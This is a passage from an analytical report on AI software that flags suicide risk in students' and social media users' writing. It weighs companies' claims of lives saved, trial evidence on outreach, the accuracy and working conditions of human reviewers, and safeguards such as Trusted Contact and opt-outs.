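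This works only if the rate in the Beacon counties would also have risen to 11 without the software. Similar rates before the pandemic make that more plausible, but the data start in 2018, which leaves only two years to check whether the two groups' rates were moving together. Beacon also wasn't assigned at random, and districts that bought the software and kept paying for it may have had more money, more counsellors or a stronger interest in mental health.

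Other things changed between 2018 and 2022 as well:

- *School reopening.* Youth suicide rates rise and fall with the school calendar, and districts returned to classrooms at different times after the pandemic closures.
- *Health insurance.* Marcotte and Rakus (2024), in *Medicaid and Teen Suicide*, linked changes in states' rules for enrolling in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, to a decline in suicide that was largest among teenagers.
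- *Crisis lines.* The 988 number opened in July 2022, during the last six months of the study, and some states answered many more calls than others.

Adjusting for region would remove some of these differences, but not those between neighbouring counties.

The effect is also surprisingly large. If Beacon covered every young person in a county, flagged half of those who would otherwise have died by suicide, and the response saved half of those flagged, deaths would fall by 25%. Flagging half would be a good result, since the programs in Spittal and colleagues' review of health records missed more than half of the people who later came to harm. Beacon also does not cover young people who have left school or attend schools in other districts. If it covered half of a county's young people, deaths in that half would have to fall by about 53% to produce the published gap.

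GoGuardian (2025) promoted the study without naming its authors or a funder. A footnote to the announcement begins "We analyzed county-level youth suicide data", which suggests the company did at least some of the work. The company wrote that the findings "strongly suggest" a role for such tools in suicide prevention, and invited readers to request a demonstration. The preprint is worded more cautiously and states that the study supports only limited conclusions about cause.

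A simple check would be to repeat the analysis for adults over 30 in the same counties. They don't use school laptops, so Beacon should make almost no difference to their suicide rate. If their rate also fell by a quarter compared with other counties, something else must be responsible.

### How Gaggle counts lives saved

Gaggle estimates that its software saved 5,790 students' lives between 2018 and 2023. In that time the software analysed 28 billion items and flagged 162 million for review, or about 28,000 flagged items for each life Gaggle estimates it saved.

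In *Spyware turned this Kansas high school into a ‘red zone’*, McCoy (2024) asked the company how it arrived at its number of lives saved. Shelby McIntosh Goldman, a vice president, said the head of the safety team reviews each of the most urgent alerts. The criteria include what the alert was about, its context, and whether it led a school to provide "intervention or support that prevented a student death". An alert that meets all the criteria counts as a life saved, and a second person audits the decision.

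The last criterion assumes what the count is supposed to show. A reviewer can confirm that a school phoned a family, but not that the student would otherwise have died. The audit checks whether two people at the company apply the criteria the same way, but both could be wrong even if they always agree.

McCoy thought Gaggle's total of lives saved was out of proportion to the number of people aged 10 to 24 who die by suicide in the United States, which was under 10,000 a year. A rough calculation supports this. The national rate for that age group is about 11 per 100,000, so you would expect about 660 deaths a year among the six million or so students Gaggle monitors, and probably fewer because most schoolchildren are at lower risk than people in their early twenties. Gaggle's count comes to about 1,160 lives saved a year. If that count is right and its students now die by suicide at about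 the national rate, they would have died at nearly three times that rate without the software.

The figures make more sense as a count of the times a school stepped in because a student seemed to be in serious danger. Alerts may well have saved some of those students, but most people in serious danger survive, so the number saved is probably far below 5,790.

The company does not keep a matching count of failures. Goldman told McCoy that the company had received no reports of a student dying after an alert, but could not confirm this because of student privacy. Even a complete record of such deaths would leave out students who died without an alert.

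Other organisations publish similar totals. GoGuardian estimates that Beacon has prevented physical harm to 18,623 students since March 2020. In China, the Tree Hole Action project, which looks for people at risk in Weibo comments, reported preventing 3,629 "potential suicides" (*Use of Artificial Intelligence-Based Strategies for Assessing Suicidal Behavior and Mental Illness*). None of these totals comes from a comparison with similar people who received no help.

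### What RAND found in schools

RAND, an American research institute, reviewed the existing evidence on school monitoring software and interviewed dozens of school staff, parents and others for its December 2023 report, *Artificial Intelligence–Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk*. The researchers found little beyond anecdotes to show whether the software was accurate or whether its benefits outweighed its harms.

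*Schools Let AI Spy on Kids with Hopes of Preventing Suicide* (Paige, Boudreaux and Ayer, 2024), a commentary for TIME, reported that no study had followed up students flagged by monitoring software to see whether they were at risk, or looked for at-risk students the software had not flagged. It also reported that no one was documenting how schools and the police responded, or whether the students got care.

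A superintendent told the RAND researchers that alerts could identify students whom staff did not know about. Their report accepts that where schools have few resources, this new information might "allow proactive response and save lives", as quoted by K-12 Dive. But a teacher described a student with a mental health problem whom the school had suspended instead of sending to a counsellor. Many schools also pass alerts directly to the police at weekends and on holidays, when no staff are available, so a student flagged then could get a visit from an officer instead of a talk with a counsellor.

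The value of an alert therefore depends on who is there to act on it. If a school's only counsellor can see five new students a week, and software raises the number of justified alerts from five to ten, the other five students may get only a phone call home. B is then much smaller for them, even though every flag is correct. *Student Privacy Compass*, a website about privacy in schools, argues that identifying students without other support will "at best, lead to no results". This is slightly overstated, since a phone call may prompt a family to find help elsewhere. But districts buy the software because they are short of mental health staff, and that shortage also limits what the software can achieve.

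Research on the other companies and platforms also doesn't show whether alerts prevent harm. *Association of Online Risk Factors With Subsequent Youth Suicide-Related Behaviors* uses data from Bark, whose free tools cover more than five million American schoolchildren. Despite its title, the study tries to predict later alerts from Bark, so it cannot show whether the alerts were right or helped anyone. Shoib, Chandradasa and colleagues (2022), in *Facebook and Suicidal Behaviour*, reviewed 28 articles and concluded that only large, well-designed studies could show whether Facebook's algorithm reduces suicides.

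### What parents report after an alert

The 2025 study of parents' reactions provides some of the evidence missing from the dispute over Meta's alerts. It surveyed 217 American parents who had received a suicide risk alert in the previous 14 days from MMGuardian, a paid app that monitors a child's phone. Of these parents, 69 (32%) first learned from the alert that their child might be at risk.

The parents often felt nervous and sad, and many blamed themselves. They commonly responded by telling their child they loved them, talking with them to find out more, and helping with coping skills. About 72% said the alert had made them closer to their child. These reports are evidence against the prediction that alerts will mostly lead to panic and badly handled conversations.

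But the sample favours good outcomes. These parents had chosen and paid for the app, and of the 290 who completed most of the survey, the researchers excluded 73 who were not at all concerned after reading the alert. The results therefore leave out many of the likely false alarms. The researchers also did not survey the children, who may have felt less close to a parent who had been reading their messages.

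### Trials of what follows detection

A controlled trial can show whether a response makes a difference, because chance alone decides who receives it. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock ran one in 2017 on Koko, an online service where people write anonymously about their problems and other users reply, and reported it in *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment*. Software checked every post for signs of a crisis, and moderators reviewed the less certain ones. In a separate test, the software had a specificity of 98% but a sensitivity of 64%, so it missed more than a third of the posts that trained staff had marked as a crisis.

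The service randomly assigned all 39,450 new users to one of two groups at sign-up, and the trial followed the 1,580 whose posts the service later flagged. All 1,580 saw a list of crisis services. In the treatment group, users who said they were not very likely to use them could also choose a reason from a menu and read a short reply. For example, people who feared that a helpline would send the police read that this happens in fewer than 1% of calls.

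Several hours later, Koko asked everyone whether they had tried any of the services. People in the treatment group were 23% more likely to say yes. If 40 of every 100 people in the control group had said yes (an invented figure), about 49 of every 100 in the treatment group would have.

Only 652 people (41%) answered this follow-up, and those who did not were slightly more likely to be at high risk. If the replies made no difference to people who did not answer, the gain in this example would shrink from nine people in every 100 to fewer than four. The result also depends on people's own reports of what they did. One of the authors, Robert Morris, co-founded Koko.

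The trial also makes false alarms harder to count. Of the people flagged, 281 said the program was wrong about them, but about 41% of those who answered the follow-up had used a crisis service. Some had probably denied a real crisis, perhaps for the same reasons that keep people from calling a helpline.

A later Dutch trial tested a similar idea and found no effect on its main outcome. Van der Burgt and colleagues recruited people whose self-test on the 113 website showed severe suicidal thoughts and who had little motivation to contact the helpline. They randomly assigned 610 to receive a short message tailored to whatever was holding them back and 612 to receive general advice. A direct link to the helpline was used by 33.1% of the tailored-message group and 35.7% of the general-advice group. However, people who received the tailored message said they were more likely to contact the helpline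 later.

The two trials may have differed because of what they measured. One recorded clicks on a website, whereas Koko relied on people's own accounts, and people may give a friendly chatbot the answer they think is expected. Koko's users had also just written about a crisis. In the Dutch trial, the direct link may have mattered more than the wording of the message. More than a third of these reluctant visitors used the link when it was in front of them, while fewer than a tenth of all those who take the self-test reach the contact page. This comparison is rough, because people who agree to take part in a trial may be more willing to seek help, but it suggests that a direct link is worth testing.

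### Contacting people who did not ask for help

In *Proactive Suicide Prevention Online (PSPO)*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019) wrote to Weibo users who had not asked for help, whereas the Koko and Dutch participants had already come to a mental health service. They scanned comments under the last post of a blogger who died by suicide in 2012, where many people in distress still write. Between July 2017 and July 2018, their program flagged 24,727 of 387,823 comments, and the team sent private messages to the 12,486 people who wrote the flagged comments. The messages offered encouragement, questionnaires, details of hotlines and hospitals, and a chat with a trained counsellor.

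About 44% of the people contacted responded in some way, and 2,321 wrote back to the team. Among the 1,403 who gave usable answers to the questionnaires, 90% reported suicidal thoughts and 52% had never sought help from anyone. This is good evidence that outreach can find people who do not call helplines. But these respondents were only 11% of the people contacted, so the 90% figure does not mean that nine in ten flags were right. The reported 69% who found the approach acceptable includes people who chose the midpoint of the scale.

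Evidence that the outreach helped is much weaker. Liu and colleagues had planned to measure depression again after a month, but too few people completed the survey, so they compared the language of people's posts before and after the contact. Words about death fell from 0.37% of all words to 0.31%, while words about the future rose too little to show at two decimal places.

There was no control group, and the team acknowledges that the change could be regression to the mean. People who have just written something desperate are often at a low point, so on average they will be doing somewhat better a month later whether or not anyone contacts them. In an American trial of a support website for men, for example, suicidal thoughts declined among the men sent to the site, but declined just as much in the control group.

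*Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* (Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues, 2026) reviews 24 studies of easily accessible help for suicidal adults, including that trial. Only three of the studies concerned outreach: Liu's project, the Dutch trial and an Israeli project in which trained volunteers replied to suicidal posts. In the Israeli study, 70% of the 116 responses were positive and 10% were negative, but these figures exclude people who ignored the volunteers.

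The evidence for helplines themselves is stronger. Studies have repeatedly found that callers and text-chat users were less distressed at the end of a conversation than at the start. In one American study, 45% of suicidal people who used a crisis chat said they felt less suicidal by the end. Most of these studies had no control group either, but regression to the mean is a less likely explanation when the change happens within a single conversation.

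The 988 helpline may also have reduced suicide deaths. According to Becker's Behavioral Health's *988 lifeline tied to 11% drop in youth suicide deaths*, 35,529 Americans aged 15 to 34 died by suicide between the launch of 988 in July 2022 and December 2024, compared with 39,901 forecast from earlier trends. The reduction was 18% in the ten states where answered calls increased most. However, those states may have introduced other mental health measures at the same time (AJMC, 2026), and the estimated reduction depends on how well the researchers forecast deaths without 988. If the effect is real, getting a flagged person to call a helpline could do a lot of good, but these findings don't show whether alerts to parents or visits from the police help.

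*Social Media–Based Professional Intervention vs Resource Provision for Youth With Suicidal Ideation* (Morgiève, Leloup and colleagues, 2026) describes a French trial that should soon add better evidence about online help. People aged 18 to 25 who have had suicidal thoughts in the past week contact the project through Facebook Messenger. Half then talk to a nurse or psychologist, who supports them and tries to connect them with ordinary care, while the other half receive a list of services. The main outcome is the intensity of suicidal thoughts three months later. The team had recruited 375 of a planned 386 participants by December 2025 and expects to publish its first results in early 2027. Because all the participants asked for help, even a clear benefit might not carry over to people whom software flags without their asking.

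No trial has compared people flagged by a program with similar people whom nobody contacted, and many operators would refuse to withhold help from someone they believed to be in danger. They could still learn something about the effect of a response by comparing people who score just above and just below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.80, people who score 0.79 and 0.81 are nearly alike, but only those who score 0.81 get a response. If the two groups later differ in how often they contact a helpline or report suicidal thoughts, the response is the likely reason. This method suits a banner, which appears automatically above a set score, better than a welfare check, which usually depends on a reviewer's judgement.

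## The case for limited flagging with human review

Nobody has shown that alerts prevent deaths, and some responses do harm even when the flag is correct. Supporters of limited flagging accept both points but do not want operators to ignore people who write that they are in danger. They would let software look for signs of more serious distress, provided that the first response is mild, the operator gets the writer's agreement before telling anyone else, and trained people make the decisions.

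Prothro proposes that the app contact the user before anybody else. It would tell the user what it had noticed and suggest contacting a helpline, the emergency services or a trusted person of the user's choice. It could add a safety plan, a personal list of steps to take and people to call in a crisis. Users could also agree in advance to let the app inform their psychiatrist if their posts suggested that they were getting worse. Prothro wants studies to prove that such an app reduces suicide attempts before anyone introduces it, a standard no system now in use has met.

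### A contact chosen in advance

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a similar design for chatbot conversations instead of posts. Since May 2026, adults have been able to name one other adult as their contact, who has a week to accept. If software detects talk of self-harm that suggests serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained reviewers then looks at the case and usually aims to finish within an hour. If they share the concern, the contact gets a short notice that gives the general reason but nothing the user wrote.

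Samaritans Radar let followers choose whose distress they would hear about, whereas Trusted Contact lets users choose who hears about theirs. The woman with 150 followers could therefore name her friend and leave out her former partner. A controlling partner could still pressure a user into naming them, though the user can change the contact at any time.

However, the feature does nothing for people who never set it up. The reporter for NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) used ChatGPT but had never heard of the feature, and neither had her editor. A colleague who opened a new account saw no mention of it, and when she asked, the chatbot suggested that she was thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was good but gave no numbers. If one in 50 of the 1.2 million weekly users who show signs of suicidal planning or intent had set up a contact, the feature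 could reach 24,000 of them and would miss the other 1,176,000.

Two psychologists who spoke to NPR disagreed about who would sign up. Ursula Whiteside, who runs peer support groups, said members had asked for an option they could arrange while thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic, expects people who have never told anyone to be more reluctant, because people with serious suicidal thoughts often believe they are a burden. If both are right, the feature would mostly help people who already accept help.

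### Who is entitled to help

Halsband and Heinrichs (2022), in *AI, Suicide Prevention and the Limits of Beneficence*, start from a simple case. Alice comes across a stranger, Bob, who is about to attempt suicide, and nobody else is near. They use five conditions from a standard textbook of biomedical ethics to decide whether she has a duty to act:

1. Bob risks serious harm.
2. Her help is necessary to prevent it.
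3. Her help will probably work.
4. Helping brings her no significant risk or cost.
5. Bob's expected benefit outweighs any harm or cost to her.

Alice meets all five, so she must help.

Halsband and Heinrichs compare Facebook to a company that uses cameras to check the condition of public structures. Now and then a camera shows someone who seems about to attempt suicide. The owner must call the emergency services, as anyone would have to, but Halsband and Heinrichs think he has no duty to watch the screens day and night or run a rescue team, because nobody can expect a private company to bear that cost. In their view, Facebook must likewise inform the authorities about cases it becomes aware of, but it has no duty to search for them.

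Facebook searches anyway, which looks generous. Halsband and Heinrichs imagine that Dave pays for better cameras, has staff watch them around the clock and goes out to each person himself. He would learn things that most people later want to keep private, but he lacks the skills and the duty of confidentiality that rescue workers have. Being willing to help does not entitle him to help this way. He should have offered his cameras to the public authorities and worked out a plan with them.

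Halsband and Heinrichs don't conclude that Facebook should stop. They assume that many suicide attempts result from illness that limits a person's ability to choose freely, so overriding someone's wishes can be legitimate if there is no morally better alternative and the intervention restricts the person's freedom as little as possible. A company that meets these tests would have to follow rules:

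- *Independent evaluation.* Outside authorities must be able to check how well the software works, including whether it makes more errors for some groups. The company need not publish the whole program, just as a drug company submits its evidence to a regulator.
- *Confidentiality.* Reviewers must keep the names of flagged people secret, as medical staff would.
- *Explicit terms.* Users must accept a passage stating that the company may call emergency services if it identifies them as being at imminent risk.

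Public bodies have a duty to create a framework for such systems and monitor whether companies follow it. Halsband and Heinrichs consider joint teams of officials and company staff, but suspect that binding rules and independent evaluation would intrude less on the company. They reject the idea that the only options are for Facebook to act alone or for nobody to act, and they criticise the EU's exclusion of the software for the same reason.

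The argument is persuasive about confidentiality and outside checks, which matter even to someone who thinks scanning is right. Its account of duty is less convincing, because whether a burden is significant depends on who bears it, and a company that already runs the software in many countries can hardly claim that running it is too great a burden.

The comparison with Alice also makes intervention look easier to justify than it is, because Alice can see that Bob is in danger. At a precision of 7%, most of the people a program flags are not in danger, so the first condition usually fails. The third depends on evidence that a response works. Intervening first requires stronger evidence of danger, such as a reviewer's judgement or the person's own answer. The rule about terms is also weak, because few people read them and accepting general terms is unlikely to count as explicit consent under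 EU law.

In focus groups with 28 young Australians, policy makers and social media staff, La Sala, Sabo and colleagues (2025) found tension over where each party's responsibility starts and stops (*Online Safety When Considering Self-Harm and Suicide-Related Content*). One young person said it is easier to put a post out and "see who replies back" than to tell friends and feel like a burden. Someone who posts for that reason may welcome a reply from a person, but has not asked a company to choose who replies.

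### What review does to the numbers

The hypothetical program that scans a million users correctly flags 4,000 of the 5,000 people with suicidal thoughts and wrongly flags 49,750 others. Suppose reviewers read all 53,750 flags, correctly judge 90% of the correct flags and 90% of the false ones, and make mistakes unrelated to the software's. They confirm 3,600 correct flags and 4,975 false ones, which raises precision from 7% to about 42%.

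Missed cases also rise, from 1,000 to 1,400, because reviewers dismiss 400 people the software had correctly flagged. At three minutes a flag, the review takes about 2,700 hours, or roughly a year and a half for one full-time employee.

Using the medium threshold with human review works better than raising the software's threshold. At the high threshold in the earlier table, the software alone made 2,820 correct flags and 9,950 false alarms. The medium threshold with review gives more correct flags and half as many false alarms, because the reviewers add information that the software didn't have.

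The result depends heavily on the reviewers:

| Reviewers' performance | Correct flags kept | False alarms left | Missed cases | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 4,000 | 49,750 | 1,000 | 7% |
| Right about 90% of both kinds | 3,600 | 4,975 | 1,400 | 42% |
| Right about 75% of both kinds | 3,000 | 12,438 | 2,000 | 19% |
| Right about 90% of correct flags but 60% of false alarms | 3,600 | 19,900 | 1,400 | 15% |

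The last row may be the most realistic. Reviewers read the same words as the software, and false alarms reach them because those words resemble real distress, so a joke without context can mislead both. Reviewers do better if they can see something the software did not use, such as the writer's earlier posts, but this takes more time and intrudes more on the writer's privacy.

Even in the 90% case, 42% is an average across confirmed flags. Someone whose score barely crossed the threshold would have about an 11% chance of being in distress after a reviewer confirmed the flag. The invented figures used earlier set the bar for a welfare check at 20%, so by those figures police should not visit that person.

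Reviewers see only flagged posts, so even perfect reviewers would miss the 1,000 people the software never flagged. An operator that tracks only what happens to its flags won't know it missed these people.

Reviewers can estimate the number of missed cases by checking a random sample of unflagged users. In a sample of 10,000 of the 946,250 unflagged users, about 11 would be missed cases. That scales up to roughly 1,000 for the whole platform, although chance alone could put the estimate anywhere between about 500 and 1,900.

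The people who check the sample must be very accurate, however. If they wrongly marked 1% of the users who were not in distress, they would add about 100 false cases to the 11 real ones and make the estimate ten times too high. Clinicians could recheck every apparent miss, or the operator could invite people in the sample to answer a clinical questionnaire. Only the questionnaire would find people in distress whose posts show no sign of it.

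### How often reviewers are right

Nobody appears to have measured the accuracy of the people who check distress flags, so the 90% figure is a guess. Studies of other reviewers mostly measure how often they agree, and that rate limits how accurate they can be. If two people are each right at least 90% of the time, they must give the same answer at least 80% of the time.

*From Days to Minutes* (2026) had doctors and nurse practitioners grade the urgency of data from patients monitored at home. Two reviewers gave the same grade in 59.7% of cases on average, so they cannot all have been 90% accurate. When they graded 20 of their own cases again, they matched their earlier grade 75.8% of the time, and the least consistent reviewer did so 55% of the time. The reviewers were clinicians doing a clinical task, though these were not mental health cases and choosing a grade is harder than answering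 yes or no.

Psychiatrists did better in *Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026). Three of them separately sorted 20 posts from r/SuicideWatch into four levels of severity. Each pair disagreed on only two or three posts, and never by more than one level. That is consistent with 90% accuracy, but 20 posts is a very small sample, and the psychiatrists worked at their own pace from written criteria. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) reports a chance-corrected agreement of 0.77 among clinicians who rated how chatbots handled simulated suicidal users. This is close to the figure for the students who labelled LoST and has the same weakness.

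### Speed, training and distress

Few companies hire psychiatrists to check flags. Keierleber (2022) interviewed eight former Gaggle reviewers for *Meet the gatekeepers of students' private lives*. Most of Gaggle's reviewers were contractors, up to 600 at a time, who earned $10 an hour. None of the contractors Keierleber spoke to had experience in mental health or school safety. They said they got the job without an interview and called the training, a slideshow and an online quiz, "a joke". Gaggle had told members of Congress that it had a "highly trained content review team".

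The company replied that contractors make only a first pass and send on anything doubtful, after which employees with several weeks of training decide whether to contact the school. This design is reasonable if contractors pass on every doubtful case, but they were under pressure to review 300 items an hour. One of them said that 99% of flags were harmless, such as pictures of sunsets and essays about the Second World War. At those rates, a reviewer would see one serious item about every 20 minutes and have 12 seconds to notice it.

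Cost explains much of this. Gaggle's reviewers read 8.7 million items in 2024–25. At 300 items an hour, that takes 29,000 hours and would cost $290,000 at the contractors' 2022 pay. At three minutes an item, it takes 435,000 hours and would cost $4.35 million. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said that contractors keep the service affordable for school districts.

Quotas also change which items get attention. According to the University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025), content moderators in India assess about 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift and often start with those that take the least time, which leads to both missed cases and false alarms. In a queue of distress flags, a long, unhappy post could wait behind dozens of jokes. A former Gaggle reviewer told Keierleber that he welcomed trivial items because they raised his hourly count and left a little more time for the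 serious ones.

Review work can also harm the reviewers. In *Beyond Content Exposure*, Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 134 African content moderators, most of whom had worked for Meta or TikTok. They found moderate-to-severe or severe psychological distress in 55% of them, including 78% of those who had worked for Meta and 47% of those who had worked for TikTok. Former moderators were more distressed than current ones, but every Meta moderator in the survey had already left, so that difference may partly reflect the employer.

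These moderators see many kinds of violent and sexual material, so the figures do not show how reading only distressed posts would affect them. Interviews with 15 of them also suggested causes other than the content, including poor pay, expired work permits and inadequate wellness programmes. Better working conditions could reduce the harm, but they would make each review more expensive. Gaggle offered group therapy to its employees but no mental health care to its contractors, one of whom quit because he couldn't sleep.

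Some reviewers still valued the work. Molly McElligott, a former Gaggle employee, said that helping a student at risk of suicide "made me feel like the day was worth it". But a second opinion can remove correct flags as well as wrong ones. McElligott also recalled a manager calling her overdramatic when she raised a possible case of abuse.

### What school-monitoring companies offer

Many school-monitoring companies do not advertise human review. In *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss (2025) studied the websites of 14 companies between February and June 2024. Ten advertised AI that flags students' activity, six advertised a human review team, and two advertised a crisis response by their own staff. Those two, Gaggle and Netsweeper, said they contact the police after hours if they think it necessary, and only Gaggle offered virtual crisis support.

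O'Daffer and colleagues probably undercount the companies with review teams. They list Gaggle as having no reviewers, although Keierleber had interviewed some two years earlier. They relied on marketing pages, which can omit or exaggerate services. Twelve of the companies monitored students around the clock, so an unreviewed alert can reach a school official or the police in the middle of the night.

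Alongside, a wellness app with an AI chatbot that American schools give to students, has the student review each flag first (Cohen, Rapoport and colleagues, 2025, *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth*). Software checks everything a student types for signs of suicidal thoughts, self-harm, abuse or danger to others. If it finds any, the chatbot says it is concerned the student is at risk of serious harm and asks, "did I get that right?"

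A student who says yes answers questions about severity, gets a crisis line number and makes a safety plan, while the app alerts school staff by email and text. If the student says no, a member of Alongside's clinical team reads the chat within 24 hours to check.

Asking students first lets them clear up a misunderstanding before anyone at school hears of it. The clinical check catches some students who deny a real crisis, which matters because some people in the Koko trial who said the program was wrong about them had probably been in crisis. But 24 hours is a long time if the danger is immediate. The app also alerts the school as soon as a student says yes, without human review, and students who learn this may start saying no.

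The design would save little work on a large platform. If all 49,750 wrongly flagged users in the example said no and staff spent three minutes checking each answer, the checks would take almost 2,500 hours, nearly as long as reviewing every flag. Alongside can do these checks because it serves far fewer people.

### What the other safeguards cost

Matching the response to the certainty of the flag makes most false alarms less harmful, though it does not reduce their number. An operator could show a helpline number to everyone the software flags, have a trained person write to those whose flags a reviewer confirms, and require a second reviewer before calling the police. In the example, if the second reviewer were also right 90% of the time and made mistakes independently of the first, 3,240 correct flags and about 500 false alarms would remain, a precision of 87%. However, another 360 people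 in distress would get only the milder response. The gain would also be smaller in practice, because two people reading the same ambiguous post will often make the same mistake.

A proportionate response also depends on how serious the distress is, which software judges poorly. Krishnan and colleagues compared programs' ratings of 516 posts with one psychiatrist's, using four levels that ranged from no personal risk to a recent attempt or immediate danger. OpenAI's moderation tool, whose scores they converted to these levels, put 21 of the 54 posts expressing passive suicidal thoughts or serious distress into the top level, which calls for emergency care. The best language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, matched the psychiatrist's level for 59% of posts and came within one level for 89%. The larger Claude Fable 5 matched 52%. The same psychiatrist wrote the criteria, the ratings and the models'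 instructions, so the study measures agreement with one clinician.

Telling people about the scanning and letting them opt out reduces false alarms among those who object and may reduce self-censorship, but it adds missed cases if people in distress opt out. Suppose 2% of the million users opt out and are twice as likely as others to have suicidal thoughts. The software and its reviewers would miss 144 people they would otherwise have found, and avoid about 100 false alarms. The American Academy of Pediatrics advises schools to explain what they track, why, and who can see it, and to consider offering an opt-out. At the schools in the Alongside study, parents received a letter about the app and could refuse. None did, which could mean that they approved or that they never read the letter.

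Quickly deleting flags limits what a leak or a curious employee can reveal, as the exposed files in Vancouver showed. Collins, Park and colleagues (2021), in *The Privacy and Equity Implications of Using Self-Harm Monitoring Technologies*, distinguish software that keeps only flagged material from software that stores everything a student does online. Deletion reduces neither missed cases nor false alarms, and it may add missed cases, because a program that judges people by two months of posts needs all of those posts. It also removes the evidence an audit needs, unless the operator counts outcomes without names.

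Confidentiality rules also limit exposure, but they are hard to enforce when reviewers work from home. One of Gaggle's contractors told Keierleber that she used to review students' files on a laptop at her child's basketball games, and others said they sometimes saw students' names.

Measuring errors separately for each group can show that a program misses far more people in one group than in another. An operator can then improve the program or lower the threshold for that group, though a lower threshold causes more false alarms among its members. This measurement requires sensitive data about race, gender or sexuality, which the operator may not hold and many users would not want to provide. It also requires large samples. If a test includes 50 distressed people from one group and the program flags 40 of them, its true sensitivity for that group could be anywhere from about two-thirds to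 nine-tenths.

Published audits let outsiders see when a program makes too many errors, though they do not reduce errors directly. Companies' objections about secrecy apply to lists of keywords but not to error rates. A California law on AI companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, is a step in this direction. It requires operators to use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts, refer users who express them to crisis services and, from July 2027, report to the state every year.

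Banning the use of flags for advertising or discipline reduces the harm to everyone flagged, including people in real distress, and might make them less afraid to write. The only cost of the advertising ban is lost revenue. A ban on disciplinary use is harder to apply, because the same software also looks for threats to other people. The superintendent of Highline schools, who supports the monitoring software Gaggle, acknowledged that it can be a disciplinary tool. A school could send distress alerts only to counsellors, but a message that suggests both despair and a threat would still have to go to someone who can act on the threat.

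### Support for everyone

Clinicians can also stop sorting people by risk. Since 2022, the national guideline on self-harm in England has told them not to use risk scales to decide who gets treatment. They assess each patient's needs instead, as Spittal and colleagues also recommend. Nobody then loses treatment because of a low score, which avoids the missed cases and false alarms that sorting produces.

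A platform cannot have a clinician assess every user. Spending an hour with each of a million users would take a million hours, compared with 2,700 hours for reviewing flags, and most users do not need a clinician.

Help that costs almost nothing per person does carry over, such as a permanent link to a crisis line or exercises for coping with stress. Schools call this Tier 1 support, which all students get before anyone identifies those who need more. It spares people the exposure that a flag can bring, and it reaches those who never write about their distress. The Dutch trial's results for a direct link to the helpline are encouraging. People may start to overlook a link they see every day, though, and platforms could test that by changing its position or showing it only at certain times.

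The benefits of universal programmes may be small. The company Alongside offers its coping exercises to all students at a school. In an evaluation by Cohen and colleagues, some of whom worked for the company, the 43 students who answered again after one month reported slightly less distress, but the 85 who answered after three months showed no clear change. Students who started with high distress had improved at both points, but the study had no comparison group, so regression to the mean could explain this.

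Alongside offers its lessons to everybody, but it also scans everything students type. Its designers evidently did not think general support was enough for a student in immediate danger. It is not enough on social media either. Someone who posts "I've made up my mind and it will be tonight" needs a quick reply from a person, and an operator that only shows everyone the same link will not know to send one.
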